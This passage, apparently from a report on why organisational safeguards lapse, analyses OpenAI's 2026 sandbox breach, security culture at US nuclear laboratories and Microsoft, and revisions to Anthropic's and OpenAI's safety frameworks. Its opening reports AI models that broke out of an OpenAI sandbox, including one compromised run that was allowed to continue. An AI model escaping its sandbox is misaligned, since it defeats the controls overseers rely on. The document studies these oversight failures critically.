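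OpenAI's case resembles that of Reason's miners. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, OpenAI ran the models without the usual guardrails because it assumed they would stay inside the sandbox. The company had a sound reason, since guardrails would have hidden what the models could do. But its confidence in the sandbox had made it acceptable to remove other safeguards, which left the sandbox as the only protection.

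There is also good evidence of pressure for output, but less evidence that it caused any lapse. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters, according to The Decoder, that the company often runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. The stricter controls after the breach slowed research further, and OpenAI said the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That gives every research team a continuing reason to ask for less monitoring. OpenAI has not described a case in which a team switched off a working control to save computing power, and the expanded monitoring is too new to know whether it will last through the next rush to release a model.

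The evidence for normalised deviance is suggestive but not firm. An unnamed OpenAI employee told TIME, according to The Decoder, that "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". That sounds like a known fault with a routine response, as damaged O-rings had become at NASA, and the June decision to let a compromised run continue fits that reading. But the employee also said that it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI could do, which is closer to worry than to complacency. The on-call staff in June may also not have understood what they were seeing. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which earlier incidents the staff compared the June one with and what they had decided about those.

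There is one plausible example of practical drift, in which reviewers sometimes assumed that an agent had not got out because it had not found what it was looking for. That shortcut could easily have replaced a stricter rule, but there might also have been no rule to replace. It is too early for a fair test of whether forgetting makes safeguards lapse, because the July breach was less than five months ago and research on rockets and drug makers suggests that attention should be at its highest now.

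### OpenAI's Preparedness team

Of the reasons safeguards lapse, losing the person or team responsible for them drew the most press coverage. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its models could contribute to catastrophes and to design safeguards. The team's subjects included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, and models that copy or adapt themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The newspaper linked the change to OpenAI streamlining its business before a stock market listing.

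The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its story and apologised in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). It understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin described both accounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The OECD's AI-generated entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, still states the dissolution as fact and omits the denial.

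The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that different senior staff are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Infobae reports that Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves. The disagreement is about whether several subject leaders under a head of safety still amount to one team. The arrangement wasn't entirely new, since a spokesperson had already in 2025 described the preparedness work as distributed across multiple teams.

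Constantin's original article may have overstated the problem in arguing that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI's technical report, published nine days later, says that an internal Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments assesses the models' capabilities and safeguards. The group also oversees the Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework. Still, a group that reviews other people's work can't fully replace staff whose daily job is to work out how the risks connect.

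The turnover in leadership is better established than the dissolution. At least three people have left the post of head of preparedness since July 2024. Engadget also reports that the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. So within a short period OpenAI changed both the person who ran this work and the person above them. A new manager who inherits a list of promises may not know why they were made.

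None of this shows that a security fix lapsed. The Preparedness team assessed what models could do, and neither the press reports nor OpenAI's account of the breach says it was responsible for the sandbox's network controls or any other repair from July. The denial also doesn't prove that every responsibility was reassigned. In its 18 August post on its safeguards, OpenAI promises to revise the Preparedness Framework but doesn't mention the team.

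OpenAI still had to settle in its August plan who must respond to an incident and who may stop or restart a run, so ownership was not clear enough before the breach, regardless of who led the Preparedness team. The plan doesn't name a person responsible for each repair, so outsiders can't check whether the reorganisation left any repair without an owner.

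## Security culture as a cause

A security fix can have a named owner, a deadline and a budget and still lapse because everyone around the owner treats it as a nuisance. Investigators tend to call this a problem of security culture, meaning the behaviour around security that people in an organisation expect, reward and tolerate in practice. The term is easy to misuse, because people can blame almost any failure on culture afterwards.

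In the invented company, the two-person rule is written in a policy document. The company's structure determines who reports to whom, for example whether the security chief works for the head of research, whose launches the rule delays. Its incentives are formal rewards, such as a bonus for launching on time. Its culture shows in how colleagues react when an engineer holds up a Friday launch because the second approver has gone home. They may wait until Monday without complaint, or one of them may lend her a login so she can give the second approval herself.

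Culture, rules, managers and bonuses affect one another, since staff also learn from a launch bonus what the company cares about. But culture is worth naming as a separate cause only if it explains something the others don't. If two teams have the same rules, managers and bonuses, and staff on only one of them share logins, culture is a fair explanation. If that team also has a bigger launch bonus, the bonus might explain the whole difference.

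### The Rudman panel's argument

The best-known case of attributing security failures to culture concerns the US nuclear weapons laboratories. A panel under former senator Warren Rudman spent three months interviewing more than 100 witnesses for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999). It concluded that the Department of Energy was "incapable of reforming itself" in a lasting way. The panel argued that the department's many attempts to reform its security had failed under different leaders, so no single leader could be the cause. It blamed an institution that resisted change, and argued that reforms would last only under a new structure.

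The record largely supports the claim that reforms kept failing. The panel counted a major reorganisation every two to three years over a dozen years, and the auditors' findings at the laboratories also support the claim. But some reforms took hold. After a 1983 report on terrorism, the department roughly doubled its security budget over five years to pay for guards, towers and alarms. Later reviewers still found faults in how the department managed these measures, yet the panel thought the laboratories had developed some of the most advanced physical security technology in the world. Most of the failures the panel listed were in computer security, vetting and counterintelligence.

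The claim about leaders is weaker. The department had nine secretaries in 22 years, which the panel took as a sign that the problem lay deeper than its leaders. But rapid turnover could also explain the failures, because a reform that needs five years can't succeed under a secretary who stays for two and a half. In the panel's own examples, new leaders seem to have been at least partly responsible. A task force under Secretary James Watkins proposed reforms in December 1990, and they all but disappeared when a new administration set other priorities two years later. Officials also told the panel that Watkins's successor had ended some of his security programmes. Deputy Secretary Charles Curtis drew up another list of reforms in late 1996, and the department dropped it after he left.

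To show that the institution itself was the obstacle, the panel needed an example of a reform that staff resisted while its sponsor was still in office. President Clinton's directive of February 1998, which ordered an overhaul of counterintelligence, was such a reform. Officials fought over its scope, and some declined to help, saying it wouldn't work. The laboratories didn't receive the implementation plan until March 1999, partly because of a seven-week gap between secretaries in the summer of 1998. By June 1999 the department reported that it had substantially met all the directive's requirements. On this evidence, staff resistance slowed the reform but didn't defeat it.

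"Institution" also covers both structure and culture. Until early 1999, Sandia answered to nine security organisations within the department. When panel members asked senior officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends." With reporting lines that unclear, staff could neglect security without feeling contempt for it.

The panel alleged contempt, describing a department full of cynicism and arrogance. It attributed some of this to scientists who resented rules written by people who didn't understand their work. But it relied heavily on the impressions of witnesses who, it acknowledged, had no agreed definition of the laboratories' culture. The argument is circular if the failure of reforms is the evidence for the bad culture that is supposed to explain it. The panel had some evidence besides the failed reforms, such as the officials who openly refused to help with the directive,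 but it had no measure of how common that attitude was among tens of thousands of staff.

The panel compared the Energy Department with NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which it said combined advanced science with respectable security. It called this "a controlled experiment of a sort", but those agencies differed from the department in mission, size and structure as well as culture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of culture. The panel also praised NASA's leadership and noted that its administrator rarely gave a speech without emphasising safety. Less than four years later the shuttle *Columbia* broke up, and investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. Experienced outsiders can evidently misjudge a culture when they rely on what its leaders say.

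### Los Alamos and its neighbours

Los Alamos and Livermore make a better comparison, since they did the same kind of work and, for decades, had the same contractor. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied weapons scientists since 1987, pointed out in *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011) that Livermore did not have the same trouble with missing disks. Livermore kept much of its classified data on a system without disks, and it didn't require the disks it had to be kept in one central store. Los Alamos did, although its scientists worked on several mesas across a large site. Gusterson thought this arrangement almost guaranteed that disks would go missing, whatever the scientists' attitudes.

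This is good evidence about disks, and it fits the later improvement when Los Alamos got rid of most of them. But it doesn't rule out the laboratory's general culture as a cause, because somebody at Los Alamos chose to keep an awkward system for years, and a laboratory that took security more seriously might have replaced it sooner.

In *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, Holian (2004), who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, tried to test this charge by comparing the laboratory's injury rates with those of other Energy Department laboratories and of DuPont, a chemical company known for industrial safety. From 2000, Los Alamos had lower rates than all of them. Holian argued that people who are careful with explosives are probably careful with secrets too, but conceded that the evidence on security was only anecdotal. Inferring security from safety is doubtful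 because a chemist who ignores a safety rule may be injured, but one who takes a disk back to the office for convenience will probably never suffer for it.

Holian also noted that Sandia and the department's Albuquerque office had lost track of similar items within the past year, yet nobody had accused either of having a cowboy culture. Critics who look for a bad culture only at the place they already distrust will keep finding it there.

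### A new agency for an old culture

The Rudman panel recognised that a cultural fault is hard to fix by reorganising. It wrote that staff attitudes would protect the laboratories better than any law or management chart, and that moving offices around would almost certainly not be enough. Its main recommendation was still a new agency, either independent or largely separate within the department.

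The two positions are compatible if structure can change culture over time. The panel wanted a director with a fixed term of at least five years, a separate budget and more freedom to hire and dismiss. Staff could then no longer block reforms by waiting for the director to leave. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, told senators that the new structure should achieve both excellent science and excellent security, according to AIP's *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (1999).

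Congress created the NNSA as a semi-autonomous agency the following year, and its later history is a rough test of Rudman's remedy. Augustine and Mies (2014), in *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, told senators that the experiment had failed and that the fundamental problems were "cultural more than organizational". They were mainly concerned with confused authority and with weapons work that ran late and over budget, so their testimony was not a direct verdict on the remedy. Mies later narrowed the claim, telling ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 24* that governance reform had failed, not all of the agency's operations.

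The evidence on security itself conflicts. Lab Manager's *Strained Relations Between NNSA and National Security Laboratories Threatens Quality of Science* reports that a National Academies committee found the laboratories' safety and security systems had become strong enough to need no special attention. But in July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at NNSA's uranium plant in Oak Ridge and reached the storage building. The plant is not one of the laboratories, but NNSA oversaw both.

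Nobody can say how much the culture changed, because nobody measured it at the start. A National Academies panel followed the agency's reforms for more than four years, and its final report, *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), describes better working relationships. The report also criticises the reform plan for having no baselines and no way of recognising success.

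### Security without the scientists' consent

Another commission examined the same laboratories soon after Rudman's panel and reached a different conclusion. In October 2000 the energy secretary asked John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, to examine the tension between science and security. The Commission on Science and Security, which reported in 2002, had met no scientist who thought protecting national secrets was unimportant and no security official who thought scientists could do without outside contacts. The two groups disagreed about which information needed protection, how much it needed, and how to protect it.

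In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Hamre described how security staff and scientists had stopped trusting each other. Security staff believed scientists would not protect secrets without detailed rules, and scientists believed security staff wrote rules mainly to demonstrate compliance. After the scandals of 1999 and 2000, the department imposed new measures on all its laboratories, including those with no classified work, and morale fell. That summer, Gusterson met one of the country's most senior warhead designers, who was going through his locked cabinets to stamp "secret" on the second-to-last page of every report in case the last page fell off.

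Hamre thought such measures could weaken security as well as science. Scientists and security officers depend on each other, because scientists can explain which details would help a rival and security officers know who is trying to get those details. If scientists regard the rules as arbitrary, they have less reason to volunteer information or to follow a rule when nobody is watching, and the best of them may leave.

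The commission therefore wanted each laboratory's director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer, strictly accountable for both. Scientists would help write security policy but would not have a veto. Protection would focus on the small share of work that was most sensitive. Hamre wanted regular checks on people with clearances, as long as the checks were selective and unobtrusive.

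The commission based these views on interviews and site visits. It did not compare breaches before and after the crackdown, so it has better evidence for lower morale than for weaker security. The department soon said that it had begun work on 39 of the 45 recommendations, according to AIP's *Recommendations For Improving Security at DOE Labs* (2002), but trust had not returned to Los Alamos two years later. When the laboratory's director shut down operations in 2004, he told staff that he didn't care how many people he had to fire to stop rule-breaking. The Los Angeles Times' *A Nuclear Lab's 'Cowboy Culture'* (2004) reported that some of them had a bumper sticker that read "Striving for a Work-free Safe Zone".

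### Microsoft's two campaigns

Microsoft has announced twice, about two decades apart, that it would put security first. In January 2002, after a series of damaging computer worms, Bill Gates told staff in a memo to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The company called the programme Trustworthy Computing and stopped work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 staff took security training and searched the code for flaws.

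The programme had measurable results. Lipner and Howard, both of Microsoft, reported in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005) that Windows Server 2003 needed 24 serious security bulletins in its first year, compared with 62 for Windows 2000. Microsoft also made security checks compulsory for new products. In 2014 it broke up the Trustworthy Computing group and moved its work into other divisions.

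In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They used a Microsoft signing key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but had put this off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open business and government accounts too. The State Department noticed the intrusion through an alert it had written itself. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

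The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said it needed an overhaul. The board, made up of US officials and outside experts, thought the company had drifted from what Bill Gates had asked for in 2002. It gave seven reasons, some of which are much better evidence about culture than others.

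Four of the board's grounds were security failures: the errors behind the intrusion, Microsoft's failure to detect it, a compromised laptop the company let onto its network in 2021, and a separate breach it disclosed in January 2024. Inferring a bad culture from these failures alone would repeat the circular argument about the laboratories. The board also cited the world's dependence on Microsoft, which is a reason to demand a good security culture but is not evidence of whether Microsoft has one.

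The remaining two grounds are more informative. Other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, so the board's judgment did not rest only on the company's bad luck. Microsoft had also published a likely cause of the theft in September 2023 and told the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft chose to leave a known error in place for four months, and that choice can be judged separately from the hack.

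Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. It expanded the programme in May 2024, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security above other priorities and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is roughly 20 times the effort of the 2002 pause. Thurrott's commentary *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* gave the effort less credit because this time Microsoft had not stopped developing its main products. The review board had suggested something close to such a pause when it advised giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially.

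Microsoft's latest figures describe its controls in some detail. *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97% of the company's user and device combinations, and that it has removed 1.4 million unused applications. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. In April 2025 the company counted 28 objectives and called five of them nearly complete. If the list hasn't changed, the 2026 report leaves ten objectives out of its three groups, and at least two of those five were still unfinished 15 months later.

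These figures come from Microsoft, and they measure controls more than culture. The closest measure of culture is the share of full-time employees who completed a training course, which was more than 99%, but the course was mandatory. The review board can't return to check, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

Serious failures continued during the programme. In May 2025 a researcher at a hacking contest demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, but attackers got around it and broke into more than 400 organisations, including the US National Nuclear Security Administration. This was a case of non-delivery, because the first patch never covered the whole vulnerability.

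That same month the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, that could have let an attacker pose as an administrator at almost any customer. The flaw was a recurrence of the 2023 problem, since Microsoft's systems again accepted login tokens where they should not have worked. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign that anyone had used it. In early 2026, BleepingComputer reported that a fault had let Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, summarise emails that customers had labelled confidential.

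The number of these cases doesn't show whether the culture has changed, because a company with that much software will have serious flaws in any year, and nobody knows how many it would have had without the initiative. The quick response to Mollema counts in the company's favour. The incomplete SharePoint repair is more worrying, because it suggests that someone closed the finding without testing for obvious variations of the attack.

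### Measuring culture before anything goes wrong

Researchers on workplace accidents avoid this circularity by surveying workers about safety and then checking whether the answers predict injuries. They ask, for example, whether a supervisor still insists on the rules when work is behind schedule. They call the result safety climate, meaning workers' shared view of how much safety really counts at the time.

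Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies, have found a link between safety climate and accidents. They report it as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found a correlation of about −0.39 between a work group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, so groups with a better climate tended to have fewer. Climate statistically accounted for about 15% of the variation between groups (0.39²). For an individual worker's view of the climate, the correlation was only −0.14, or about 2% of the variation. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (Clarke, 2006) found an overall correlation with accidents of about 0.22 in size, or 5% of the variation, which held up across settings only in studies that measured climate before accidents.

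The order of the survey and the accident matters because an accident can change how workers answer. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Part of the link between poor culture and accidents therefore comes from accidents making the culture worse. Climate also predicted injuries less well over longer periods, so a good survey result today is weak evidence that a safeguard will work in several years.

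Injury counts can mislead too. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared construction companies' official injury records with workers' medical claims. Companies with a poor safety climate had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, while those with a good one had left out 47%. A low count may therefore mean that people are careful or that they don't report injuries. This is a further problem for Holian's comparison, and for any ranking of AI developers by the number of incidents they have disclosed.

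Similar questionnaires exist for security, but much less evidence supports them. *The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire* (Parsons and colleagues, 2017) tested one that asks people what they know, think and do about matters such as passwords and suspicious emails. Among 112 university students, those with higher scores handled phishing emails better in a laboratory. The study measured behaviour, but only that of individual students facing one kind of attack, so it doesn't show that a company with a high average score keeps its fixes in place for longer.

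A developer could run a more relevant test itself. It could survey every engineering team in January, have outsiders test the teams' controls throughout the year, and check whether the teams with worse survey scores had more lapses. It would need to keep the survey answers anonymous, because staff who are afraid of their manager will give the answers the manager wants.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

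Outsiders have no such survey for OpenAI, so they have relied heavily on one dispute. In July 2024, the New York Times revealed the 2023 forum intrusion. It reported that executives had told staff and the board but not the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also didn't inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

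Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's safety research, warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had first shared a memo on this with colleagues and some of the leadership. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to members of the board. He said the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

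OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. By his account, the stated reason was that he had leaked information by sending three outside researchers a safety planning document, from which he had removed anything sensitive. He said the company also told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of just warning him. But a spokesperson told The New York Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that the company disagreed with his description of its security, and had dealt with the forum intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

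If that last point is right, the forum intrusion can't be the incident that followed his memo. Accounts that treat the two as one event may be linking a break-in from early 2023 to a warning about something else.

If Aschenbrenner's version is accurate, managers punished an employee for taking a security warning to the people responsible for overseeing them. That would be direct evidence of what those managers tolerated, though it would concern only a few managers and one employee. It would be better evidence than a breach, because it wouldn't depend on whether an attacker succeeded. If OpenAI's version is accurate, the company enforced a rule against leaks, which doesn't suggest that it neglected security. The memo, the warning and the dismissal letter are not public, so outsiders can't tell which version is accurate. They also can't tell from either version whether the forum repairs lasted.

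The dispute may have affected the security culture whichever version is true. Colleagues had to guess why he had gone, and an engineer who believed his account might hesitate to report the next weakness. To find out whether that happened, someone would need to know how many employees raised security concerns before and after his dismissal, what happened to those employees, and whether OpenAI fixed what they reported.

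The leaders of OpenAI's July 2026 response knew little about what staff had seen in May. One reason may be that staff were afraid to raise the alarm, and another may be that they had no clear person to tell. In its August plan, the company assumed the second reason and promised escalation rules.

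## Exemptions and rewritten commitments

In 1999, after the scandal over Chinese espionage, the US Department of Energy began giving lie-detector tests to staff in sensitive jobs at its weapons laboratories. By 2006 it had dropped most of the programme. That may have been the right decision, although it could look like another reform abandoned because the laboratories resisted it.

Congress wrote the polygraph tests into law and then expanded them until more than 20,000 people could have faced one. Scientists objected that a polygraph, which records signs of stress such as pulse and sweating, can't tell a spy from a nervous physicist. The National Research Council reviewed the evidence in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) and largely agreed. It considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, who all take a fairly accurate test. If examiners set the test to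 catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. If they set it to protect loyal employees, only about 40 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The council accepted that fear of the test might deter some spies or produce confessions, but still judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees.

The department first proposed to keep the programme as it was. A few months later, its deputy secretary told senators that it would cut mandatory screening to about 4,500 people, and the final rule of 2006 ended general screening of staff without a specific cause. The department did this through public rule-making, which required it to publish its reasons and take comments. It kept other counterintelligence checks.

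In 1994, the same department exempted Los Alamos and Sandia from background checks on foreign visitors, another safeguard that staff found burdensome. But while there was good evidence that the polygraph didn't work, there was no comparable evidence against the background checks.

### Six ways a promise can shrink

The invented company from earlier sections promised that two people would approve any access to its model weights. It could weaken that promise in several ways without breaking it.

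| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| A waiver for one system | The newest model's storage may skip the second approval until launch |
| A group left out of scope | Senior researchers no longer need a second approver |
| A threat no longer covered | The rule no longer has to stop an employee who works for a foreign state |
| A later deadline | The search for other exposed accounts moves from June to December |
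| A looser threshold | The rule applies only to models above a higher level of capability |
| A control never applied to new work | The company starts training on a partner's servers, and nobody extends the rule to them |

Someone has to decide to grant a waiver or set a new deadline, so these changes usually leave a record. But a control can fail to cover a new kind of work without anyone deciding to exempt it.

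Five questions help to separate a sound exemption from an erosion of the promise:

- What is the reason, and is it specific enough that somebody could show it to be wrong?
- Which named person approved the exemption, and does that person gain from it?
- When does it end or, if the change is permanent, when will somebody review it?
- Which substitute safeguard protects against the same threat in the meantime?
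- Does the public know or, where details would help an attacker, does an independent overseer?

The polygraph decision had no end date, but that matters little when a control doesn't work. The question about the substitute control should usually count most, because a company can answer the other four with good paperwork and still leave its model weights unprotected.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

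Anthropic published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It matched levels of model capability with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In October 2024, Anthropic extended the required interval for its evaluations from three months to six, after finding that it had finished the latest ones three days late, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The change was meant to avoid rushed tests that might miss what a model can do. This is a reasonable concern, but a one-week grace period would have covered the delay. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to show the safety margin the policy required, and it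 amended the policy to note that its methods couldn't yet predict such a margin with confidence. Outsiders know about these lapses only because the company reviewed itself and published the result.

In the same rewrite, Anthropic dropped a promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. It doesn't mention this change in its main version history. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections, in May 2025, it had no public definition of ASL-4, and a spokesperson described the 2023 policy as outdated.

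Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. It originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee controlled by a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would have ASL-3 protections.

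Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused the company of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". By his reading, the standard no longer required protection against employees with any access to "systems that process model weights", a phrase the policy didn't explain. Outsiders couldn't tell how many people this excluded. In a later online argument, one critic had understood the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people but thought another participant's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

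Anthropic called the revision minor. The policy's version history describes what changed but not why, and refers readers to the changelog. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company chose the higher standard as a precaution, without being sure that the model needed it. This weakens the criticism a little, but a company still has to meet a standard that it announces early.

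There is a case for the exclusion itself, because an engineer who needs the weights for daily work is very hard to stop, and admitting that the defences don't cover such a person is better than making a promise the company can't keep. As partial substitutes, Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included approval by several people for access to weights and a programme against insider threats, though it described those plans as non-binding. But the amendment had no end date, and its timing made it look like a way of passing the test. Announcing it months earlier, with a reason and the number of people it covered, would have answered most of Greenblatt's complaint.

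The footnote also left unclear whether the exclusion covers people outside the company. The post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that "insiders" means Anthropic's own employees. If so, the standard still has to protect against staff at Amazon or Google who can reach the servers holding the weights. Vague wording can therefore commit a company to more than it intended, as well as to less.

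### Version 3 and the promise to pause

In December 2025, METR counted Anthropic among eight companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting development. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later. The old text had committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the industry-wide recommendations. The difference is large for security:

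| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses | Probably security at about level 4 of RAND's five |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research projects; central logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for signs of insider threats | About level 4 again, and even malicious insiders with the highest access gain little help in causing a catastrophe |

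In 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 standard. They returned in 2026 as a threat that the industry should stop, while Anthropic's own plan is to watch for them.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the personal views of Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

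Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the critics' case, drawing on the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. It quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". It also reports Karnofsky's best argument for the change, which is that the threat of a costly pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. But a promise that tempts a company to misjudge its own models has a real drawback, and a weaker promise with honest measurements might be safer.

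In place of the old commitment, version 3 requires Risk Reports, which set out how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified. Outside experts are to review some of these reports. A later amendment gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board, the power to approve the choice of reviewers. These measures provide information but don't prevent theft. Anthropic also publishes security goals and grades itself on them, but calls them "not hard commitments".

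Anthropic explained its reasons for the change well and gave good public notice, but its substitute for the old commitment was poor. It also made the change before the danger it described had appeared. The old policy already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals didn't match them, so the company could have kept the promise until a rival actually forced it to change course.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

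OpenAI's framework also makes a conditional exception for rivals' releases. In December 2023, OpenAI issued its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) as "a living document". Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), added a section on "marginal risk" that lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities there and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim to be more protective.

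These conditions settle most of the five questions in advance. The reason is specific, the notice is public, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. But the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws the model. The minimum level of protection also depends on the rival. If OpenAI had ten layers of protection and the rival had two, OpenAI could go down to three and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the rival becomes more reckless, because OpenAI's model then adds less to the existing danger.

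In Version 2, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It reasoned that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and said it would address the problem through its usage rules and misuse investigations. The company also gave safety drills lower priority than continuous attack testing, which it considered more durable. That would be a good exchange if the testing covers everything the drills did, including whether staff know how to respond to an alarm.

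OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as having stronger requirements. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the structure clearer and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

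A dispute in February 2026 gave that criticism some support. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its framework requires such models to have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. Gallagher reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, but the requirement, in the next column of the same table, contains no such condition. The critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI had in effect exempted the model by interpreting the requirement rather than changing its text, so outsiders had no edit to find.

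### The rewrite announced in August 2026

If a model is at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that level needs. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical before it had finished its new framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 18 August it wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Some Astra training and evaluations already met its new security requirements, but a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI confirmed the Critical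 rating on 1 September. Financial Express reports in *OpenAI's Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here's why it matters* that OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient to release the model under the existing framework. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

Whether OpenAI kept its rule about halting depends on when it had "specified" the Critical standard. The framework lets the company decide that itself, and the new requirements appeared in a blog post. An outsider can't easily tell whether the partial pause in August met the rule's requirement to halt.

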